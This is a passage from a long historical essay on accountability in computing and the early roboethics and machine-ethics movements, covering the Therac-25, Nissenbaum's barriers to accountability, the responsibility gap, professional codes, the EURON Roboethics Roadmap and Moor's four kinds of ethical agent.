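In February 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. The approved repairs included a circuit that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller, an FDA official, who could not promise that all the software errors were gone but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

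Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that designers were still replacing hardware protection with software. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read reports on in those years, somebody had concluded from a calculation of probabilities that the accident could not happen. Because she looked only at accidents, her findings do not show how often such calculations are right, but they are a good reason not to rely on the calculations alone.

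### Four barriers to accountability

Leveson and Turner wrote that they did not want to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else. They thought it a serious mistake to attribute an accident to one cause, and wanted other engineers to learn from the Therac-25. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thought that this excused too many people. Her article *Computing and Accountability* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1994, and Weckert reprinted it in *Computer Ethics* (2007).

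Nissenbaum began with an example of accountability, in which a teacher hit by a spitball asks the class who threw it and a boy at the back raises his hand. He may have been aiming at someone else, and his friends may have put him up to it, but he has answered for what he did. She wrote that we normally blame someone for harm only if they helped to cause it and were at fault, whether through intention, recklessness or carelessness. Liability, the duty to pay compensation, can exist without fault. Under strict liability, for example, a dairy must compensate people who fall ill from its spoiled milk even if it took normal care. People often confuse responsibility with liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, and then ask only who pays.

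Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for what computers do. The first is the problem of many hands. Programmers, safety engineers, executives, hospital administrators and technicians all helped to cause the Therac-25 overdoses. The technicians were closest to the harm because they pressed the buttons, but they had little way of knowing what was wrong. The people who made the important decisions were further away. Nissenbaum insisted that this makes blame harder to trace but does not remove it. She faulted the inadequate testing, a safety analysis that ignored software, and AECL's slow response to reports of injuries.

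The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug". But engineers who know this have less excuse for removing the interlocks. Almost any safety engineer could have predicted that the program would contain some dangerous error, even if nobody could have been expected to predict the eight-second race condition.

Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, when people say "it was the computer" and look no further. This fits the Therac-25 only partly. For most of the period, the people involved suspected other causes, such as a switch, the hospital's wiring and the heating pad, rather than the program. The computer became a scapegoat afterwards, when most accounts blamed a software error alone. Leveson and Turner agreed with Nissenbaum on this point, calling such accounts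 misleading and dangerous.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim every right of an owner but commonly use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the product does. AECL differed from a company selling word processors because it made a regulated medical device and patients could sue it. But it also claimed proprietary rights over its software and refused to show the source code to the hospitals that used it. The Georgia patient's lawsuit was settled, so no court decided who was liable.

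Nissenbaum wanted the profession to define a standard of care for judging whether a programmer had been negligent. She also favoured strict liability for consumer software and for systems with a large effect on people's lives. Leveson and Turner's article contains evidence for and against strict liability. They complained that fear of liability makes companies hide serious engineering mistakes, but they learned much of what they knew about AECL from testimony in lawsuits.

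### Blaming the computer itself

At an ACM conference in 1995, Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett presented interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates. Of these students, 83% credited computers with some form of agency, meaning that computers make decisions or have intentions, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

The first result is less surprising given that programmers routinely talk about what a program "decides" without meaning much by it. The second is harder to dismiss. It involves only six people, but they were learning to write software and presumably knew that somebody had written the program that went wrong.

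Three years earlier, Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn had argued that such students are mistaken. Their article *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*, also in Weckert's collection, compares two falling boulders that each kill someone. One falls because the ground gives way, and the other because a man who wants the victim dead pushes it. Only the man is morally responsible, because only he has beliefs and intentions. Friedman and Kahn relied on the philosopher John Searle for the claim that computers have neither. Searle's argument is controversial, but they needed it to hold only for computers as people could conceive of them in 1992.

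They were more interested in designs that make people forget this. Their main example was APACHE, a program that used data about patients in intensive care to determine when to withdraw life support. Hospitals were not yet using it on patients. If the program could switch off the equipment itself, it would look like a decision-maker to the family, and the doctors could distance themselves from the death.

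APACHE's developers wanted it only to advise doctors. Friedman and Kahn doubted that this would be enough to leave the decision with doctors. If the advice was usually good, staff would come to trust it and eventually follow it almost automatically. A doctor who disagreed would seem to be challenging the whole medical community, and the program would in effect make the decision. Friedman and Kahn had no hospital data to support this prediction, but the pressure they described is familiar to people who have had to overrule a usually reliable instrument.

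Friedman and Kahn drew two rules for designers from this. The first is that a system should protect its users' sense that they are the ones acting, so it should not reduce them to mechanical tasks whose purpose they can't see. The second, which roboticists deliberately break when they give their machines faces and voices, is that a system should not imitate a being with intentions. A person who drags a file into a picture of a dustbin knows who deleted it, but this is less clear when the file is deleted through a conversation with a computerised assistant. Friedman and Kahn had some evidence for the second rule. In a simulated nuclear accident, plant operators expected an advisory program to know about failures in the cooling system without being told, although the experimenter had explained the program's limits to them.

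### The responsibility gap

All these arguments depend on the assumption that somebody wrote the program. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked who is responsible when a machine changes its own behaviour by learning. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot learns its routes by trial and error, and after six months it discovers a quicker way round a corner and knocks over a patient. Its programmers did not write that manoeuvre and could not have tested everything the robot might learn, and the hospital did not choose it. According to Matthias, we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee, so nobody is responsible in such cases. He called this the responsibility gap, and suggested insurance so that everyone involved would share the cost of the harm.

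Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini replied two years later that control is the wrong test, or at least can't be the only one. The law already deals with harm done by people whom nobody fully controls. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, a court can hold the parents responsible for failing to supervise the child, even without a clear causal chain from the parents to the damage. Engineers could likewise be held responsible for a learning robot they had trained or supervised badly. The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from product law, under which a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger or for overlooking one that was easy to foresee. He found criminal law much harder to apply, because it punishes moral agents and a robot isn't one.

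These replies deal well with compensation, but Matthias had also addressed it, by proposing insurance. The main disagreement is about what a person must foresee to be blamed. Matthias required foresight of the harmful act itself, but ordinary judgments of negligence require less. We blame a man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground even though he cannot know which child will pick it up. The makers of the delivery robot could foresee that a machine that experiments with its route near frail people will sooner or later hit one, and they could have limited its speed.

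The Therac-25 case supports the critics. The machine's software did not learn, yet its makers still did not foresee how it would behave. Matthias could reply that AECL's engineers could read their code and find the error, whereas nobody can read a trained neural network that way. This is a real difference, but it matters mostly when the makers have tested the machine carefully, limited what it can do and watched it in use. If it then does harm that nobody could have expected, there may well be no one to blame, as sometimes happens with a new drug.

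### What the profession adopted

The ACM rewrote its code of ethics in 1992, shortly before Clarke asked the professional bodies to re-examine theirs. The new code has 24 commitments, which members make in the first person. They promise to avoid harm to others and to evaluate computer systems and their possible risks thoroughly. The accompanying guidance tells them to report signs of danger at work and, if their superiors do nothing, to consider going outside the organisation.

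That is a lot to ask of an employee. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who helped explain the new code to ACM members, had pointed out the difficulty the same year in *Do Engineers have Social Responsibilities?*, another of the articles Weckert reprinted. American journalists can expect public support when they protect a source, and professors have academic freedom, but engineers have no comparable protection when they defy an employer. Johnson concluded that engineers have duties to society as human beings, but not yet as engineers, and that the profession would have to change before it could fairly demand more of them.

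The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society then wrote a joint code for software engineers, which they approved in 1998 and published widely in 1999. Its eight principles cover the public, clients and employers, the product, professional judgment, management, the profession, colleagues, and the engineer's own continuing education. The code is more specific than the 1992 one. Engineers must accept full responsibility for their own work, disclose dangers to the appropriate people, and approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. AECL's staff seem to have sincerely believed that their machine could not overdose anyone, but this rule would not have excused them, because their belief was not well founded.

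Donald Gotterbarn, who led the work on the joint code, explained the thinking behind it in 2001. He argued that several people can be responsible for the same failure to different degrees, and that each also has a duty to prevent the next one. He rejected the search for a single guilty person whose discovery clears everyone else. He criticised Leveson and Turner for concluding that nobody could be held responsible for the Therac-25. This criticism is too harsh, because they declined to assign blame but did not say that nobody deserved it. Gotterbarn also believed that computing disasters would not have occurred if practitioners had accepted his view of responsibility. That is too optimistic, because conscientious people also write bugs.

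In 2010 a group of academics and practitioners led by Keith Miller, a computer scientist, published five rules on moral responsibility for computing artefacts, by which they meant anything that includes a running program. No society adopted them as a code. In substance they are:

1. The people who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, together with the others who do so and those who knowingly use it.
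2. A person's share of responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use.
4. Designing, deploying or using an artefact responsibly requires a reasonable effort to consider the people, organisations and other technology around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

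The second rule directly addresses the problem of many hands. Under the fourth, AECL should have considered an operator who types quickly, sees dozens of meaningless error messages and cannot hear the patient. The fifth would apply if someone told a hospital that there had been no other injuries, knowing that there had been. These are moral rules and don't settle who pays. By contrast, a British group proposed in the same year that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

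The word "foreseeable" in the first rule allows Matthias's gap to remain, because the makers of a learning machine can say they did not foresee what it learned. The ACM's next code, adopted in 2018, makes this excuse harder to use. Its guidance on evaluating systems calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or else not deploy it. A company that releases such a system and stops reassessing its risks therefore breaks the code, even if no one could have foreseen the accident that follows.

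## The roboethics movement inside the IEEE, 2004 to 2007

Gianmarco Veruggio, an engineer at Italy's National Research Council, wanted roboticists to discuss ethics before a disaster, unlike the computer scientists who had debated the Therac-25 after it killed people. In January 2004 the School of Robotics, an association he led in Genoa, brought roboticists to Sanremo to meet philosophers, lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and theologians. Within two and a half years the people around him had a committee inside the IEEE, a workshop at its main robotics conference, and a 42-page document that sorted the ethical problems of robots by type of machine.

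### Sanremo

The symposium took place on 30 and 31 January at Villa Nobel, where Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, spent his last years. According to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), the school had two partners, roboticist Paolo Dario's laboratory in Pisa and José Maria Galvan's theology institute at a pontifical university in Rome. The school announced the event at a press conference in the Italian Senate, so it evidently wanted public attention as well as academic discussion.

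Dario and Galvan had worked together on what Galvan called "technoethics", the ethical side of technology. Galvan spoke about it at a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001, and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* published his article on it in December 2003. Dario became interested because his job was changing. Engineers had built industrial robots for trained specialists, but now they were trying to build robots that could work alongside anybody.

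Veruggio coined the narrower word "roboethics" in 2002, partly because it recalls "bioethics", and first used it officially at Sanremo. Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, wrote that naming a thing gives it reality, but the Latin maxim he cited in support means that names follow from things.

In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) argued for discussing the ethics of robotics early because nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their sciences' applications only "under the pressure of dramatic and troubling events". People in many countries had then demanded that scientists stop the work or accept strict controls. He expected the same to happen in robotics, since the public was already asking whether robots could endanger humanity. He quoted Bill Joy, who feared that they could, and J. Storrs Hall, who hoped for machines morally better than people.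 He thought such questions were justified, if sometimes overdramatic.

Veruggio therefore had two reasons to act: to prevent harm and to protect robotics from a public backlash. Genetic engineering supports his argument less than nuclear physics does, because biologists met in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for gene splicing before it had hurt anyone. The roboticists also had less evidence than Leveson and Turner, who could study lawsuits and keystrokes in the Therac-25 case. The Roadmap says that robotics had "not yet been affected by practical ethical cases", so the people at Sanremo mostly had to argue from forecasts.

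### Three attitudes among roboticists

Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, listened to the two days of debate and identified three attitudes. Some roboticists were not interested in ethics, because they considered their work purely technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. Others asked short-term questions in terms of "good" and "bad", and wanted robots to follow social conventions such as treating people with respect or helping the elderly. Cerqui thought these concerns important, but pointed out that they reflected the values of today's industrialised countries.

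The last group of roboticists thought about the long term and worried about unequal access to technology between rich and poor countries, or between young and old people. They wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. Cerqui thought they were implicitly asking what robots are for.

Readers who know later debates about AI may misread "long-term" here, because many writers now use it to refer to superhuman machines and the survival of humanity. The original meaning is missing from a history of roboethics on the website of IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, which reduces the third attitude to concern about questions that may arise "in the long term" and does not mention poor countries.

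Cerqui gave no numbers. But people who attend a symposium on ethics are presumably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so if some of them still thought ethics was none of their business, the attitude was probably common in the field.

### Fukuoka and the Technical Committee

Less than a month after Sanremo, on 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. It lists three expectations for the next generation of robots:

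1. They will be partners that coexist with human beings.
2. They will assist human beings both physically and psychologically.
3. They will contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

These sentences predict what robots will do but place no duty on anyone who makes or sells them. The declaration also calls for standards that would help the public accept robots, and for public organisations to adopt them first. It is closer to an industry's promise than to a code of ethics. Japan's government was taking a more practical approach at the same time. According to IRI, officials found it hard to write rules in advance for robots among people, so in 2003 they set up special zones around Fukuoka with looser regulations, where engineers could test robots and observe the results.

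The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set up its Technical Committee on Roboethics in 2004. The founding chairs were Dario, Kazuo Tanie of Japan, and Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who later designed software to keep armed robots within the laws of war. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) quotes the committee's scope. It was to study first the unintended use of robotics research in war, then the protection of "human integrity" when people interact with robots or have robotic parts in their bodies, and finally the idea of robot ethics itself. The committee could address the use of research in war only by organising meetings and publications.

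The committee held its first workshop on 18 April 2005 in Barcelona, during ICRA, the society's annual conference. Arkin spoke about warfare, Dario about joining machines to the human body, and Takanori Shibata about robots that imitate emotional creatures. Atsuo Takanishi compared how people in Japan and Europe see robots, and Galvan gave a theologian's view. People working in Italy gave four of the seven talks.

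Three more workshops followed at two-year intervals. At the 2007 workshop in Rome, Veruggio presented the Roadmap, and a South Korean ministry announced a charter of robot ethics. Ten years later, IRI could find no trace of the charter. The 2009 workshop in Kobe added the environment and the technical reliability of robots to the topics. For the 2011 workshop in Shanghai, the IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics hoped to develop rules for a kind of ethical quality assurance that would prevent unethical uses. It also invited papers on "algorithms for moral behavior", a subject the Roadmap had deliberately left out.

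### A week in Genoa

EURON, a network of European robotics researchers inside the European Commission's research programme, funded the Roadmap. In 2005 it agreed to fund an "atelier", or working meeting, on roboethics. Veruggio first planned the meeting for Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

The organisers chose participants who had taken part in earlier events on the subject, were open to other cultures and interested in applied ethics. After discussion by email, each prepared a long contribution on their own speciality and shorter ones on other topics, including some they were not expert in. The School of Robotics then edited the results. More than 50 people contributed, and Veruggio reported in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper from later in 2006, that over 50 more had offered to comment. This was a wider group than at Sanremo,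 but the first criterion favoured people who already agreed that robotics needed an ethics of its own, so engineers with Cerqui's first attitude were unlikely to be invited.

In 2005, Veruggio had wanted the meeting to survey the main ethical systems of different cultures and religions, and to produce a "Rosetta Stone" that would adjust ethical guidelines to each of them. The Roadmap contains neither, though it has a list of international treaties and declarations and some remarks on how cultures differ, including the sweeping claim that machines in Japanese mythology are always friendly.

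### How the Roadmap works

EURON already had a technical roadmap for the next 20 years of research. Veruggio's group adopted its classification of robots with a few changes, grouping machines that raise similar problems for society. For each group, the Roboethics Roadmap describes the technology and then lists benefits, problems and recommendations, usually in a few words each. This table gives examples from all eight groups.

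| Group | Machines | A problem | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Robots with a human shape | Behaviour that designers can't predict | Record what the robot does |
| Advanced production systems | Factory arms | Lost jobs | Retrain workers |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Cleaners, babysitters, networked houses | Loss of privacy | Monitor the mental health of lonely people in such homes |
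| Network robotics | Teams of robots linked by the internet | Hackers | Update standards for tolerating faults |
| Outdoor robotics | Machines for mines, farms, sea, air and space | Overexploitation of the planet | Study the effects on nature |
| Health care and life quality | Surgical robots, artificial limbs, care robots | A breakdown during surgery | Form a joint committee with bioethicists |
| Military robotics | Autonomous tanks, drones, powered suits | Inability to cope with a complex battlefield | Promote public debate |
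| Edutainment | Robot kits, toys, art, sexual robots | Children confusing the real and the artificial | Have psychologists monitor the effects of toys |

The Roadmap sorts problems by type of machine, so an engineer who builds surgical robots can go straight to the relevant page. This also makes it repetitive. Unpredictable behaviour caused by learning appears under both robot servants and military robots, and uncertainty about who is liable appears under servants, networks and military robots. Each time, the Roadmap names the problem without analysing it, so the reader doesn't find out whether the answer should differ between a robot servant and a military robot.

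The taxonomy fills only about a third of the document. Most of the rest is background for engineers, including short definitions of ethical theories and an explanation of how an oath differs from a code or a convention. The Roadmap also advises professionals to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for measures against a serious threat even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. It adds that precaution should not paralyse research. Its advice on toys suggests that it favoured research over precaution, since it warns that robot toys could make children lose "touch with the real world" but recommends only that psychologists monitor children who have them.

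### A humanoid in the taxonomy

The Roadmap covers humanoids most fully, predicting that they will raise nearly all the problems of other robots. It begins with the robot's mind and defines intelligence in engineering terms, as the ability to do what users want. A robot that works among people has to learn about its surroundings, including which things around it are human, and to learn from the results of its own actions. It therefore acts with some autonomy, so its designers can't always predict what it will do.

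This is close to the reasoning behind Matthias's responsibility gap, but the last step needs more support. A designer can let a robot learn to recognise people while fixing the maximum speed and force of its arms, which rules out the worst movements even if the designer can't predict every one.

The Roadmap expects owners to use humanoids mainly where a human shape matters, because the robots are expensive and delicate. Examples include caring for the elderly, looking after children, guiding museum visitors and serving as sexual partners. The benefits include help for Japan's ageing population.

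Suppose such a robot is helping an old woman out of her chair at home, and she falls. The Roadmap's recommendations would apply as follows:

- **Safety:** if nobody could guarantee that the robot would lift her correctly, its operator should have been able to limit its autonomy, for instance to fetching and carrying.
- **Security:** hardware and software keys should have prevented anyone from tampering with it.
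- **Traceability:** a recorder like an aircraft's black box should show what the robot did.
- **Identifiability:** a serial number, like a car's, should help investigators to find out who made and owned it.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords should protect what the robot has recorded about her.

Veruggio's group wanted standards committees to turn these points into international technical and legal rules. The points are sensible, and the recorder is probably the best of them. A record of keystrokes on the Therac-25 would have saved Fritz Hager and the operator much of the work of finding out what had happened. A recorder is less informative when the robot has learned its behaviour, because it can show that the robot pulled too hard but not why.

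The recorder also conflicts with the woman's privacy. It can explain a fall only if it was already running, so it may film her all day. Encryption keeps strangers from seeing the footage but doesn't settle whether the manufacturer, an insurance company or her children may see it. The Roadmap recommends both the recorder and the encryption, one line apart in a short list, but doesn't mention this conflict.

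It also lists more problems with humanoids than remedies. It predicts that humanoids will take jobs and that people may become attached to them, panic, or feel subordinate to them. It adds that long before they could become conscious, humanoids could be "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings". The five technical rules are precise, but they cover only problems that an engineer can solve by adding a component, so they don't address any of these. The remaining advice is a vague recommendation that engineers learn to monitor the wider effects of their technology and promote the spirit of the Fukuoka declaration.

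### Ten years, and people first

The Roadmap considers only developments that its contributors could reasonably foresee within ten years. It therefore says it is premature to discuss robots with consciousness, free will, dignity or emotions, and it leaves out whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves and whether they owe robots the respect due to human workers.

The Roadmap also studies the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. It leaves aside any ethics programmed into the robot, which Veruggio and his co-editors classed in 2011 as the second of three levels. It gives two reasons. Some human problems were already urgent, such as the use of military robots against people who have none, terrorism, and implants that alter the body. Programmers would also have no basis for putting ethics into a robot's control system unless roboethics first became established in society.

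The second reason is persuasive but incomplete, because programmers can also discover that a rule which sounds clear leaves important cases undecided, as Weld and Etzioni did with their file-deleting agent. Work on the machine can therefore improve the human debate. In December 2006 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued for a broader approach. In an article whose summary Capurro reprints, he proposed that robot ethics should cover the ethics built into robots, the ethics of their designers and users, and the way people treat robots. He saw robots and people as parts of one system, in which a robot might gradually gain more moral ability.

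Veruggio and Fiorella Operto gave further reasons for leaving robots' rights aside in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview about five years after Sanremo. Operto, Veruggio's colleague at the School of Robotics, had organised the symposium with him. Veruggio said that people should secure human rights for everyone on Earth before discussing rights for robots. He also rejected what he called the Pinocchio principle, the idea that a robot which imitates human functions ever more perfectly will become human. In his view, human intelligence depends on a body and an upbringing, so even a perfect imitation would belong to a different species. He also held that when a robot shows an emotion, only the person watching feels anything. He suggested writing a robot's "intelligence*" with a star to distinguish it from the human kind.

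The star is a useful reminder, but the Pinocchio argument shows only that a robot would not be human, which is less than Veruggio seems to have wanted to prove. Dogs aren't human either, and most people think they can suffer. The Roadmap's original argument, that the question could wait ten years, was more modest and easier to defend. In 2016, hardly anyone had to decide a practical case that depended on whether a robot was conscious.

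The Roadmap's other forecasts were not cautious, despite its ten-year limit. Its introduction predicts that robots will be the first "alien intelligence" humanity meets, at some time this century. The Roadmap also predicts that people will rapidly adopt humanoids in many situations, but ten years later most humanoids were still in laboratories and demonstrations. It lists neural networks and machine learning among the techniques in use, but does not predict how quickly learned software would change the field after 2012.

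### A list without priorities

The Roadmap names thirteen principles for roboethics, including human dignity, privacy, informed consent, fair sharing of benefits and responsibility towards the biosphere. It doesn't explain them or, unlike Asimov's laws, put them in order of priority, so it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose between an old woman's privacy and her safety. Elsewhere it says that a code of conduct should provide ways of reconciling contradictory principles, but it offers none for its own thirteen.

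Veruggio answered that the Roadmap was never meant to be a code. The Roadmap describes itself as a preliminary directory of topics, open to correction by parliaments, industry, schools and the press. It adds that the people in Genoa were not an official committee entitled to draw up a declaration of principles. In *Model behaviour*, a magazine piece written after the Korean announcement, Veruggio argued that a charter should contain answers, whereas roboethics was still identifying "the real questions".

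This was a fair reply in 2006, when about 50 people had met for a week. It weakened over time because the directory barely changed. *Roboetica* (Veruggio, 2015), the slides for a lecture in Italy, lists the same eight groups of robots in the same order.

Some of the missing work took place in ETHICBOTS, a European project that ran from 2005 to 2008 and shared several people with the roboethics group. Veruggio and Operto write that its researchers took cases such as surgical robots, cleaning robots and learning machines, assessed the technical risks and predictability of each, and then compared it with shared values such as liberty and dignity, European cultural assumptions, and existing ethical rules. The project also produced a priority rule for shared control, under which the person should have the highest rank that an analysis of costs and risks allows. If there is good reason to let a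 robot override people, the robot should undergo a systematic ethical review. The rule leaves a lot to the analysis, but an engineer could apply it to a real design more easily than a list of thirteen nouns.

### Who wrote the history

Much of what is known about how roboethics began comes from its founders. The Roadmap's section on its own "pre-history" starts with the Tokyo workshop of 2001. Veruggio's 2015 slides list the milestones of the field, and at least six of the eight entries up to 2011 are things he wrote, organised or edited. The list omits Clarke's articles of 1993 and 1994, the AAAI's 2005 symposium on machine ethics and the British rules for roboticists of 2010.

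The Roadmap's bibliography shows that the subject is older. It lists Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992), James Gips's 1995 paper on ethical robots, and Clarke's work on Asimov, although it gives Clarke's initials as A. C., apparently confusing him with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Operto acknowledged in the interview that roboethics "was not born without parents" and had taken its principles from older fields of applied ethics. She said that many of its problems were already familiar from computer ethics and bioethics.

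IRI, which was outside Veruggio's group, also treats Sanremo as the official beginning, saying it was the first event to bring a group of roboticists together on the subject. Capurro credits Veruggio with the word "roboethics". Veruggio's group seems to deserve credit for the name and for getting roboticists to discuss ethics at their own conference, but not for inventing the subject.

The organisers were roboticists, which matters more than their account of the past. Veruggio said roboethics had two aims, to encourage robotics that benefits people and to help prevent its misuse. He also feared that legends about rebellious robots could lead society to obstruct research. People who want a field to grow have a good reason to keep it safe, but they may be slow to oppose building a particular machine. None of the Roadmap's recommendations, even those on military robots, opposes building one.

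Veruggio replied in the interview that staying out would be worse, because multinational companies would then decide how robotics developed. He wanted roboticists to work with philosophers and lawyers rather than leave moral questions entirely to them. He also became firmer about weapons. He said that no country alone should decide to give robots a "license to kill", and in his 2015 slides he opposed such a licence outright.

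### The committee after 2011

The committee's page, IEEE RAS's *Robot Ethics*, lists sessions at philosophy and AI conferences in 2011 and 2012, publications by the committee's chairs, and an article about the committee due in the society's magazine in December 2013. The list stops there, which may only mean that no volunteer has updated it. The committee's stated scope has also become more general, covering the ethical consequences of robots, especially autonomous ones, and no longer naming warfare or bionic systems.

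The committee still exists in 2026. IEEE RAS lists Jim Tørresen of the University of Oslo as its corresponding chair, with Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Praminda Caleb-Solly and Edson Prestes as co-chairs. None of the founders or the 2011 organisers remains.

Some of the Technical Committee's original task now also belongs to IEEE RAS's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee*, led by Ludovic Righetti. This committee monitors the misuse of robotics and its "dual use", meaning the military use of civilian technology. It proposes concrete actions to the society's governing committee, from good research practice to policy advocacy, whereas the Technical Committee's recorded work consists mainly of meetings, talks and publications.

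## Programs that reason about ethics, 2005 to 2007

Veruggio's group had postponed the question of building ethics into robots, but other researchers, mostly in North America, were already writing programs that reasoned about ethics. They met at an AAAI symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005, a few months before the roboticists gathered in Genoa. AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers from the symposium, on subjects from Asimov's laws and utilitarian robots to the legal status of machines. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, edited the papers with Chris Armen. The Andersons then edited the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on the same subject, and several contributors developed their symposium papers for it.

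These researchers wanted to prevent harm, whoever might be to blame for it. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, though its designers may be at fault. An autonomous machine that unknowingly does harm may be equally blameless, but that doesn't protect the people it hurts. They gave a modest example of a machine already making decisions about people. After Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, his credit card company's computer flagged a sudden purchase of petrol and refused his card. A phone call solved the problem, but they asked how people would feel if a medical system refused a relative an operation in the same way.

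### Moor's four kinds of agent

The philosopher James Moor gave the field a classification that researchers still use. He published it in the special issue, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it with more examples:

1. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride in races.
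2. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount, but it contains no principle about theft.
3. An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when its principles conflict. Moor imagined a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane.
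4. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adults are the standard example.

The interlocks on the Therac-20 made it an implicit ethical agent. Weld and Etzioni's planner is harder to classify. It reasoned about its constraints, but a constraint about copying files to tape is hardly an ethical principle. Moor accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes a matter of degree.

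James Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents might never exist and implicit ones would not be enough as machines became more independent. The Andersons added that a machine with explicit principles can use them to justify its actions and to decide what to do in situations its programmers never considered.

In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) gave three reasons why explicit agents would be hard to build: there is no single agreed ethical theory, machine learning is limited, and computers lack the common sense needed to recognise harm. A year later he called the lack of common sense probably the most serious objection. The relief robot would have to know more facts than anyone would think to write down, such as that insulin spoils in the heat and that a proud old man may say he is fine when he isn't.

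Moor replied that a robot could do well in a limited set of situations without being competent everywhere. He answered the objection about theory by arguing that people often decide well without a procedure that gives the right answer to every moral question, so a robot might manage with whatever imperfect procedure they use. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because nobody knew what that procedure was.

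### Top-down and bottom-up

Engineers usually start from a specification, and Allen and colleagues noted that there isn't one for moral behaviour. They expected each profession to approach the problem in its own way. Engineers would add ethics as another set of constraints, either hard ones that the machine never breaks or soft ones that it may stretch to meet other goals. The machine would then behave inoffensively as long as it stayed in situations its designers had predicted.

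A philosopher would probably choose a top-down approach, which means encoding an ethical theory and using it to rank the machine's options. But moral principles often conflict or give no answer, and some require impossible calculations. A utilitarian robot that meets a fallen patient in a hospital corridor would have to compare all the consequences of stopping with all the consequences of driving on, and those consequences never end. Allen made the same point about people in an interview, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that nobody has time to compute all the consequences, so moral agents also need dispositions to react in the right way.

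In bottom-up approaches, designers try to produce such dispositions without starting from a theory. The machine might learn from examples, or a programmer might breed successive generations of programs and keep the ones that behave best. A psychologist would compare this to how children acquire a sense of morality. Allen and colleagues thought this might be the most feasible route, but observed that the process is unreliable even with children.

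Two of the 2005 and 2006 projects took very different bottom-up approaches. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested searching the web for what people say about an action and following the majority, reasoning that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to a variety of new cases. But he concluded that principles are also necessary, because an agent needs them to question and revise what it has learned.

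Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005) had already added a third option, a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The obvious way to build one is to give the machine some principles and let it learn how to apply them. Later writers don't always use these labels the same way. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, call training a machine top-down and constraining it with rules bottom-up, the reverse of the original meaning.

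A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Wallach and Allen's later book, *Moral Machines*, defended top-down designs because people can understand them more easily. This matters in a hospital, where somebody may have to explain to a family why a machine acted as it did.

### Proof before action

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made the strictest top-down proposal in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They wanted a robot to act only when a program could prove that the action was permissible. The proof would use a deontic logic, which has symbols for "ought" and related ideas. People would choose an ethical code, translate it into formulas, and add formulas that describe the robot's surroundings. The researchers favored no ethical theory and expected users to choose, and even to combine a utilitarian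 rule about painkillers with a stricter one about mercy killing.

They preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass any number of tests and still fail the next. Their example is an intensive care ward in 2020, where two robots work overnight. The first looks after a woman on life support, and could switch it off so that five other people get her organs. The second looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The staff can choose between four codes:

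- Code J requires the first robot to end life support.
- Code J* includes J, and also requires the second robot to delay the drug.
- Code O requires the second robot not to delay the drug.
- Code O* includes O, and also requires the first robot not to end life support.

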